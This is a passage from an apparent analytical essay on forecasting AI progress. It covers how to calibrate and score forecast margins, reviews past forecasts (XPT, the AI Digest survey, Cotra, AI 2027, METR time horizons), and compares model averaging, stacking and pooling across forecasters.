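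Testers can measure part of this error by raising the token limit until the score stops improving. On a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit, so more tokens would have made little difference. If the score is still rising when the test ends, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. A developer who stops there has to guess the margin, when a longer test could have measured it.

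## Checking AI margins against what happened

Forecasters can also check the margins on their forecasts once they know what happened, but only if they recorded both the raw output and the adjusted forecast in advance. If they kept only the adjusted forecast, they can tell whether it was accurate, but not whether the margin made it better or worse.

### How to test a margin

A forecaster's record needs one line per forecast, giving the quantity, the date, the source that will settle it, the raw and adjusted percentiles and, later, the outcome. The forecaster can then count how often outcomes fell outside the ranges and widen the ranges if necessary.

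The forecaster should also check whether the misses lie mostly on one side, by noting the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell. If the forecasts are sound, about half the outcomes lie above the median. If nine out of ten do, the forecaster has probably been guessing too low, since ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that lopsided only about 2% of the time. Some quantities, such as error rates, fall as AI improves, so the forecaster has to subtract their percentiles from 100 before counting them.

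Open Philanthropy published a test of this kind on 69 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, all resolved by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias because forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out. Moving every forecast in the same direction would have made one group more accurate and the other less accurate. Some of the questions had little to do with AI, such as those about supercomputers that mainly run numerical simulations.

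A margin can make forecasts more accurate and still harm the person who relies on them. In this example, a forecaster makes every predicted wait for a capability 50% longer. A security team has its safeguards for each of three capabilities ready on the forecast date. It loses nine units for each year the safeguards are late and one unit for each year they are early.

| Raw date (years from now) | Adjusted date | Actual arrival | Loss with raw date | Loss with adjusted date |
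|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| **Total** | | | **3.0** | **5.75** |

The margin cuts the average error from 12 months to 7 but nearly doubles the team's loss, because the team is late once. A forecaster who knows how readers use the forecast should score both versions by the loss each would have caused those readers.

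Grading forecasts early also distorts the results. The highest score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast for December can prove too low by March but can't prove too high until the year is over. A question about when AI will first do something resolves early only if progress is fast. Early results therefore exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate AI progress.

### Forecasts that were too slow

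In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts predicted risks and technologies. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have resolved, out of 172. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
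|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad result is an example of the early-grading problem, since the question would still be open if AI had been slower.

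The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. So the forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

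Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The group's median was much more accurate than the typical forecaster, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Many of the questions suited simple rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Even so, anyone who adjusts a forecast by judgement should record the plain trend next to it, because the adjustment may well make the forecast worse.

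The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's late-2025 forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

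The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks comes from a test with only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two, so they were too low by only about three problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

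The experts' forecast of growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 is 1.2 doublings over the remaining eight months or so, or one every seven months, which is METR's long-run trend. With the more recent doubling time of four months, the forecast would have been 6.4 hours. The panel may not have thought of the slower rate as a margin, but its median left out the recent speedup, and most of the expected growth had happened within three weeks.

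The panel also raised its longer-term forecasts. On a ten-level scale of AI's impact by 2040, where level 8 is comparable to electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Nobody can check these answers yet, so the revisions show only that the panel came to expect a larger impact.

Forecasts based on computing power have also underestimated progress. Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors was close on developers' spending and the cost of computing power, but it assumed that better methods would raise efficiency by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is a 243-fold gain instead of the 3.7-fold gain the report's rate implies, so the estimate was too low by a factor of about 65.

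The 30% came mainly from measurements of how much less computation it took to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Methods improved faster on harder problems, where developers hadn't yet found the easy gains. Cotra also rounded the rate down, while acknowledging that others might reasonably round it up. The report's tenfold allowance for inefficient designs also made the forecast date later, so at least two of its cautious choices added to the largest error.

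Forecasters can also test a multiplier directly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revisits an earlier guess that AI's 50% time horizon would be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. The ratio turned out to be about twenty, and could plausibly be more than a hundred. The adjustment was in the right direction but at least five times too small.

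### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

The January forecast was a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, Cotra considered this much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier.

The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In the March post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if METR could find a way to measure it.

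METR updated its time horizons on November 20 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that means 40 hours at 50% reliability, it falls at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast.

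The January median was therefore too low, but the forecast was not as bad as it seemed in March. Outcomes should reach the 80th percentile or higher one time in five. Cotra's upward adjustment to the past trend was in the right direction but much too small.

The March guess now looks too high, because going from 40 hours to 100 would take nearly five months at the current rate, and less than one month of the year is left. The comparison isn't exact, because Cotra was guessing about tasks like those in METR's old set, and AI might do better on those than on the open-ended tasks METR has added.

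Cotra's January post on Planned Obsolescence also forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. The best model then scored 154, the index was rising by 15.5 points a year, and Cotra's median for the end of 2026 was 169. Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The three-point gap equals a little over two months of growth at that rate, so Cotra's forecast, which just followed the trend, was about right.

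Cotra gave a median forecast of $110 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. Nobody can grade this forecast yet because it depends on the companies' December sales.

### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

In late 2024 and early 2025 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents mostly expected rapid progress, and half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the outcomes. Respondents could also give an 80% range, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained the outcome.

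| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
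| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66% after first publishing its analysis, so the 86% may be out of date.

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. Widening every range to match past errors, as Shlyakhter suggested for other fields, would have made them only about 6% wider. The revenue ranges needed to be about 60% wider, so a single multiplier based on the whole survey would have done almost nothing for the question where people were most overconfident.

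Part of the revenue miss came from the survey's starting figure. The survey put the companies' annualised revenue at $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives about $19 billion, which is closer but still far too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold. A forecaster who attributed the entire miss to caution about growth would overcorrect.

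Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so the question about it was never resolved.

Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their *AI 2027* scenario in a different way, by comparing how far each quantity had moved with how far they had predicted it would. A pace of 75% means that AI took a year to make nine months of the scenario's progress. In February, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace at about 65% and found most of the scenario's descriptive predictions on schedule. By July, new data had raised the figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%, depending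 on which measures they used and how they combined them.

The 65% figure depends on giving each category of prediction equal weight. If every prediction counts equally, the February mean is 75% and the median is 84%, largely because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A writer at Second Thoughts objected that even 65% made the scenario look too accurate, because the authors estimated that coding uplift had reached only 17% of what they predicted. Part of that gap arose because they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, was now above it.

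The authors' median dates were later than the scenario's, so a pace below 100% doesn't show that their forecasts were too fast by the same amount. Their medians may have been close to correct.

By November the comparison had changed again. Using METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speedup was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That estimate is contested and covers only one company, while the earlier grades combined many public measurements. But research speed matters more than most of those measurements for predicting what happens next.

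Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks are still much too fast. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google released about their own work to estimate their models' time horizons, the length of research task the models could complete with 80% reliability. Horizons inferred from the same models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the estimate from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the estimate from Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long as either estimate.

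The 80% standard may explain some of this gap. If a quarter of the tasks in a real workplace are impossible, perhaps because the idea behind an experiment was wrong, no AI can complete 80% of them. Naam acknowledges this criticism, as well as the objection that Anthropic may be ahead of both companies. Redwood Research, which looked at 50% reliability, found that horizons on AI companies' internal tasks were only two or three times shorter than on METR's.

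METR's own results support part of Naam's case. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a forecaster had added a margin because benchmarks exaggerate practical ability, that margin would look too large for coding scores, but about right or too small for tasks that require judgement.

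### Lifland's margin in hindsight

Lifland moved the forecast for the superhuman coder from the model's date of December 2028 to 2030. This is a rare case in which a forecaster published both dates and later revisited the margin. In August 2026, Lifland was glad to have made the change and thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date.

But no superhuman coder had arrived, so Lifland was comparing the old margin with a newer forecast, not an outcome. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. An AI that can replace a company's researchers should also be able to do its coding, so if that forecast is right, the original model's date was at least a year too late and Lifland's adjusted date at least two years too late.

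The margin could still have been reasonable when Lifland chose it. Rebuilding the old model revealed serious faults, and allowing for them would normally improve a forecast. If AI arrives in 2027, the old model will have come closer partly by luck, because its faults offset a speedup it hadn't predicted.

### What a few linked outcomes can show

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. This overstates the evidence against the superforecasters because it treats the outcomes as independent, when a model that is better at mathematics problems is usually better at academic questions too. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance would equal the lowest of the four probabilities, which is 2.3%, or 1 in 43.

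The true figure is between these. For the experts, the range is 1 in 500 to 1 in 12. The superforecasters were probably biased toward slow progress, but the experts may just have been unlucky.

More recent outcomes also share a cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, because computers can check the answers automatically. A forecaster who underestimated this method would have predicted too little progress on coding tests, mathematics tests and time horizons, and could easily count one mistake as three.

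Adding forecasters doesn't solve the problem. The AI Digest survey collected 906 ranges, but they covered only seven outcomes. If FrontierMath scores had jumped in December, dozens of ranges would have missed the result at once.

The outcomes are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise AI time horizons by 28–47%. A 40-hour horizon, which is on the edge of the 60% range in Cotra's January forecast, would become 51 to 59 hours, well outside it. Forecasters can avoid arguments about grading by naming the exact published figure that will settle a question, but they should be careful about treating a narrow miss as evidence about AI.

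### Why correcting for the last miss can overshoot

In December 2024, while the AI Digest survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. Epoch AI's reviewer had thought a score of 75% by the end of the year quite reasonable, and blamed the mistake partly on reading too much into o3.

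The direction of the errors can change from one year to the next. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark but far too low on revenue, at about $17 billion against the survey's figure of $30.5 billion. Lowering all the benchmark forecasts for 2026 to compensate would have made the time horizon forecast worse. *AI 2027* moved its dates later during 2025, then earlier in April 2026. The AI Futures Project attributed the second change to coding agents improving faster than expected over the previous three to five months.

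A miss is partly lasting bias, which will affect the next forecast too, and partly luck, which won't. How much to correct depends on the size of each. If both follow bell curves and the forecaster starts with no reason to expect bias in either direction, the best correction is

average miss × *B*² / (*B*² + *L*² × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*)

Here *B* is the standard deviation of lasting bias among similar forecasters, *L* is the standard deviation of the luck in a single forecast, *n* is the number of forecasts, and *r* is the correlation between the luck in any two forecasts. The table assumes that AI arrived eight months earlier than forecast on average, that *B* is three months, and that *L* is six months.

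| Number of forecasts | Correction if luck is independent | If the correlation is 0.5 | If all share the same luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 months | 1.6 months | 1.6 months |
| 5 | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.6 months |
| 20 | 6.7 months | 2.6 months | 1.6 months |

After a single miss of eight months, the forecaster should move the next date less than two months earlier. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of forecasts from the same period would justify moving it only 2.7 months earlier. Forecasts from other years help more, because the same chance events are less likely to affect them all.

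Nobody knows *B*, *L* or *r* accurately for AI, so a forecaster can't use the table to find the right number of months to move a date. The table does show why moving it by the full amount of the last miss is usually too much. The exception is when the forecaster can find and fix the cause of the miss. If the expert panel was too low because it assumed a seven-month doubling time, its members can replace that assumption with a better estimate and leave the rest of the forecast alone.

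## Replacing a margin with a weighted set of models

Forecasters can replace a bad assumption only if they know which one is bad. But they often have several believable models and no good way to choose between them. They can pick one and move its forecast date part of the way towards the others, or they can use model averaging, which gives each model a weight and combines their forecasts.

### A margin that hides the early risk

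Suppose a fast model gives a normal distribution for the arrival of the Automated Coder centred on 2029, and a slow model gives one centred on 2033. Each has a standard deviation of one year, and the forecaster finds both equally believable. There are at least three ways to combine them:

- Add a two-year margin to the fast model, which moves its whole distribution to 2031.
- Average the percentiles. The fast model's 10th percentile is 2027.7 and the slow model's is 2031.7, so the average is 2029.7. Doing this for every percentile gives exactly the same distribution as the margin.
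- Use a linear pool, which averages the probabilities. The chance that the AI has arrived by any date is half the fast model's chance plus half the slow model's.

| Method | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of arrival before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year margin, or averaged percentiles | 2029.7 | 2031.0 | 2032.3 | 2% |
| Linear pool | 2028.2 | 2031.0 | 2033.8 | 25% |

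The slow model gives almost no chance of arrival by early 2028, so the pool reaches 10% only when the fast model reaches 20%, which happens 0.84 standard deviations before 2029.

Both methods give the same median, so a reader who sees only the median can't tell which one the forecaster used. But the security team loses nine times as much from being late as from being early, so using the margin, it would plan to be ready by 2029.7 and expect a 10% chance of being late. If the two models are equally likely to be right, the chance is 38%.

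A wider margin could fix most of this. The variance of a linear pool is the average variance of the models plus the variance between their centres. Here that is 1 + 4 = 5. A single bell curve centred on 2031 with that variance has its 10th percentile at 2028.1, close to the pool's. But the forecaster needs both models to work out how much to widen the curve.

Forecasters may worry that they can't justify precise weights. How much this matters depends on which percentile the reader uses.

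| Weight on the fast model | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2027.8 | 2029.3 |
| 50% | 2028.2 | 2031.0 |
| 40% | 2028.3 | 2032.0 |
| 20% | 2029.0 | 2032.7 |

Cutting the fast model's weight from 50% to 40% moves the median by a year but the 10th percentile by only two months. Even at a weight of 20%, the 10th percentile is earlier than the one the margin gives. Rough weights are therefore enough for a team preparing for an early arrival, but anyone planning around the median needs to choose them carefully.

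### Where the weights come from

Bayesian model averaging bases the weights on how believable each model was beforehand and how well it fits the data:

weight of model *k* = prior*ₖ* × fit*ₖ* / (sum of prior × fit over all the models)

The prior is the probability the forecaster gave the model before seeing the data. The fit is the probability of the observed data under the model, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. This average penalises very flexible models, because a model that can match almost any data assigns a low probability to the data observed.

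A straight line and a curve growing by 10% a year fit the earlier measurements of 10, 11 and 12.1 about equally well. Suppose the forecaster gives each a weight of 50%, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The line predicts 13.15 for the next measurement and the curve predicts 13.31. If the result is 13.3, it is about three times as probable under the curve, so the curve's weight rises to 75%. For the measurement after that, the line predicts 14.2 and the curve 14.64. If the result is 14.6, the line's weight falls to about one in 8,000.

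That is how it should work if one of the two models is true. If neither is, the method still gives nearly all the weight to whichever is less wrong, and the forecaster ends up almost certain of a false model.

Stacking avoids this by choosing the mixture that would have predicted best. It finds the weights *w* that maximise

sum over past outcomes *i* of log(*w*₁ × *p*₁(*i*) + *w*₂ × *p*₂(*i*) + …)

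where *p*₁(*i*) is the probability that model 1 gave to outcome *i* without having seen it. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 100%.

Bayesian model averaging and stacking can give very different weights. Suppose model A gave a 60% probability to six of ten past outcomes and 10% to the other four, while model B gave 10% to those six and 60% to those four. The full record is 36 times as probable under A, so with equal priors Bayesian model averaging gives A a weight of 97%. Stacking gives A only 64%, because B did much better on four outcomes and including it improves the combined forecast.

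Stacking suits AI forecasting better in principle, since nobody believes any of the models is exactly true. But it needs a record of predictions and outcomes, and the outcomes that matter most haven't happened yet.

### Four curves through METR's data

The reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows how little we can conclude from the existing record. It uses a model from educational testing, treating METR's tasks like exam questions. Each AI has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty *b*, and the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve with θ − *b*. Tasks that take people longer tend to be more difficult, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

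The author then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line means that time horizons grow exponentially, doubling about every 4.3 months. The fitted quadratic and power law are both superexponential, and the fourth shape levels off. All four fit the data about equally well, but they give very different dates for reaching a 50% time horizon of one month, or of 125 years, which is a possible requirement for an Automated Coder.

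| Shape | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

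The intervals are too narrow, as the author acknowledges, because the analysis treats the human times as exact. The straight-line and quadratic forecasts differ by 10 months for the one-month horizon and by 31 months for the 125-year horizon, so a constant margin that covered the gap at one month would be far too small at 125 years.

A linear pool handles this without any adjustment. If the three rising curves get equal weight, the 10th percentile for the 125-year horizon is around March 2029 and the median around September 2030. Adding the curve that levels off, with the same weight as the others, moves the 10th percentile only about two months later, but it moves the median more than a year later and puts roughly a quarter of the probability on never reaching that horizon. Whether to include a plateau therefore matters a lot to someone planning around the median but little to the security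 team.

The data can't determine the weights. The author scored each curve on how well it predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about six points. The author considers this a tie and writes that "your priors rule here". One shortcut is to make each weight proportional to *e* raised to the score, but a six-point difference would then become odds of about 400 to one, nearly eliminating a curve because of a difference that may be noise.

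The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the author's prior guess, so a forecaster who used this model would get a posterior that mostly reflects their own prior.

### A disputed tenfold correction

The reanalysis also claimed that METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too long. The argument depends on how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length.

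Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty, or odds of four to one. Suppose also that half of one-hour tasks are harder, with odds 20 times lower, and half are easier, with odds 20 times higher. The AI then succeeds on 17% of the hard tasks and 99% of the easy ones, or 58% overall. The hard tasks lower the average far more than the easy ones raise it, because 80% is already close to 100%. An AI with a 50% chance on the average task would still succeed on 50% overall.

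A random task must therefore be shorter for the AI to have an 80% chance of success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes on random tasks. METR's figure was about 15 minutes.

The author estimates in the summary that the correction shifts forecasts by no more than about a year. This is roughly right for the superexponential curves, but the author's straight-line dates move by 20 months. By the log₂(*k*) rule, a 25-fold correction would cause that shift at 4.3 months per doubling, and 25 is close to the ratio of 21 minutes to 0.8 minutes. Someone who weights the quadratic and the power law equally, and requires a 125-year horizon at 80% reliability, would get an average date of mid-2030 without the correction and spring 2031 with it.

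Commenters who work with METR disputed the correction. METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, hard and easy, so the variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. The author conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's figure as the one for a task of average difficulty. A statistician who does some work with METR agreed that random tasks were the right standard. The statistician had built a similar Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's.

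The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks no person had completed, whose lengths METR had to estimate. The reanalysis counts errors in those estimates as real variation in difficulty. This could have a large effect, because only about five of the 30 longest tasks had human completion times at that point.

So two careful models of almost the same data disagree about current ability by more than a factor of ten. An average of the four growth curves wouldn't show this disagreement, because all four are based on the same method of measuring ability. To cover it, a forecaster has to include both methods of measuring ability and several ways of extending the trend.

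### Testing curves on later data

Predicting results left out from the middle of a record is easier than predicting the future. In its study of whether AI progress has sped up, Epoch AI used the harder task to test eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well the curve predicted later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the error over the following six months. To test whether a curve had won by luck, Epoch AI dropped individual observations and checked whether the ranking changed.

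Epoch AI's analysis used four measures of capability. On three of them, the best forecast came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models progressed two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

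The size of the speedup depends on the method too. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for a break in the trend of its capabilities index and found a 90% speedup in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October of that year.

A forecaster could use errors like these to set stacking weights, but the weights would favor curves that do well over six months, while the forecast may have to cover five years. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that success over short periods can be a poor guide to success over longer ones. They had about 30 language models forecast quantities that grow rapidly and may then stop growing. One test used 1,339 measles seasons in American states before the vaccine. The more capable models tended to be more accurate two weeks ahead (a rank correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate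 twenty weeks ahead (−0.41).

The more capable models had extrapolated the growth. This helped while cases were rising, but when the epidemic peaked, the models' 90th percentile forecasts were far too high. The same reversal occurred with simulated epidemics, but not with series that grew in a straight line before crashing. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that Brazil's hyperinflation might end with a currency reform, but went back to following the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high.

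More information sometimes helped. The more capable models did better again when Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date for COVID-19 cases. People who forecast AI progress also know a lot about their subject, and an epidemic has a built-in reason to peak that AI progress may lack. Still, forecasters who weight curves by their recent success will favour the steepest ones while growth lasts, so they should keep some weight on a slowdown. Those who use language models to help with this work have another reason to check the extreme percentiles.

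### The plateau that didn't arrive

A slowdown can also get too much weight. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*). The curve was steepest on June 6, 2025, which implied that the fastest progress was already over.

The S-curve matched past horizons much better than METR's exponential did, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But the comparison favoured the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A 20% error adds 576 to the squared error in minutes for a two-hour horizon but only 0.04 for a one-minute horizon, so the S-curve only had to match the few newest models to score well. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fair and that they had tested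 the curve only on the data used to fit it.

An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. The last model in the data was released on November 19, 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days later, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

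Ge and colleagues' other model multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. They proved that a product of S-curves that take off at regular intervals grows roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. On this view, past exponential growth shows only that breakthroughs have kept coming. The model put the steepest point of the reasoning curve in June 2026, and its forecast stayed close to METR's trend until July, then levelled off.

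By November there was no sign of this. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. Ge and colleagues had called their forecast a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous prediction, and had asked others to check which models did better as data came in.

A forecaster who gave the four-and-a-half-hour ceiling a weight of 25% in February should now give it almost nothing. A ceiling of one year of human work would have fitted the same data, and no evidence since then counts against it. With a weighted set, the forecaster can drop the ceiling that failed and keep the other models. Someone who had added two years to the date "in case progress slows" would find it harder to say how the new evidence should change that margin. Naam reports that horizons on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than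 extrapolations from benchmarks implied, which is a reason to keep some kind of slower model in the set.

### Three methods, one set of authors

The AI Futures Project turned one of its own margins into a weighted model during 2026. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) described a simple extrapolation of the leading AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. The authors used their judgement to factor this into their final forecasts, but it wasn't part of the model.

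By August 2026 the model had three methods, with revenue added to time horizon and coding uplift, and the AI Futures Project gave coding uplift the most weight. The uplift an Automated Coder would provide is easier to specify than the time horizon or revenue that would correspond to one, and uplift seems to grow more like a simple exponential. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and revenue is the least direct evidence of coding ability.

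Kokotajlo's forecast gives uplift a weight of 49.9%, according to figures a reader quoted in the comments at AI Futures Project. Time horizon and revenue share the rest. Readers particularly doubted the revenue method. Sales can grow because customers start pilot projects or suppliers finance the customers' purchases, and competition can hold down revenue while capability keeps rising.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "independently" gave basically the same answer. How much confidence this should add depends on whether their errors are independent. If each method has an error with a standard deviation of two years, and the errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 1.2 years. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, it is 1.9 years, and the three methods are worth about as much as 1.15 independent ones:

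effective number of methods = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Several facts suggest a high correlation. All three methods set one requirement inside the same model, which then simulates growth in computing power and AI's effect on research in the same way. Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three. He guessed them before anyone calculated the dates, which prevents deliberate matching, but a general expectation of fast progress could still have influenced every guess.

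Such influence seems to be common. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to give higher forecasts for benchmark scores, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. That could be consistent reasoning, but someone who doubts that the benchmarks measure what matters can expect rapid progress on them and still think human-level AI is far off.

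The authors' own forecasts suggest that the person matters more than the method. They all had the same three methods, and Lifland and colleagues published these dates for the Automated Coder in August, after each author's final adjustments:

| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
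| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are more than two years apart. A reader who wants to average over real disagreement would do better to pool the three authors' forecasts than the three methods. How the forecasts are pooled makes little difference for early dates, because a pool's 10th percentile always lies between the lowest and highest 10th percentiles of its members, and here both fall in the first half of 2027.

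Kokotajlo's final 10th-to-90th percentile range covers 39 months. The range for the uplift method alone was 54 months, from November 2026 to May 2031. Some of the narrowing may come from the other two methods, and some from the extra confidence Kokotajlo took from their agreement.

Despite that agreement, how much AI was speeding up research came as a surprise in November, because all three methods shared the part of the model that was probably wrong. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues used a more varied set of methods, with several simple extrapolations alongside the full model. Extrapolating research taste put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of tasks automated at Anthropic gave late 2027, and extrapolating the speedup that staff reported gave mid-2028. These methods share less structure, but several rely on evidence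 from one company.

Giving each method to a different person, who sets its inputs without seeing the other results, can make the methods more independent. An easier test is to change a shared input, such as the growth of computing power, and see whether all the dates move together. If they do, agreement between the methods is little evidence that the input is right.

### Whether to average probabilities or percentiles

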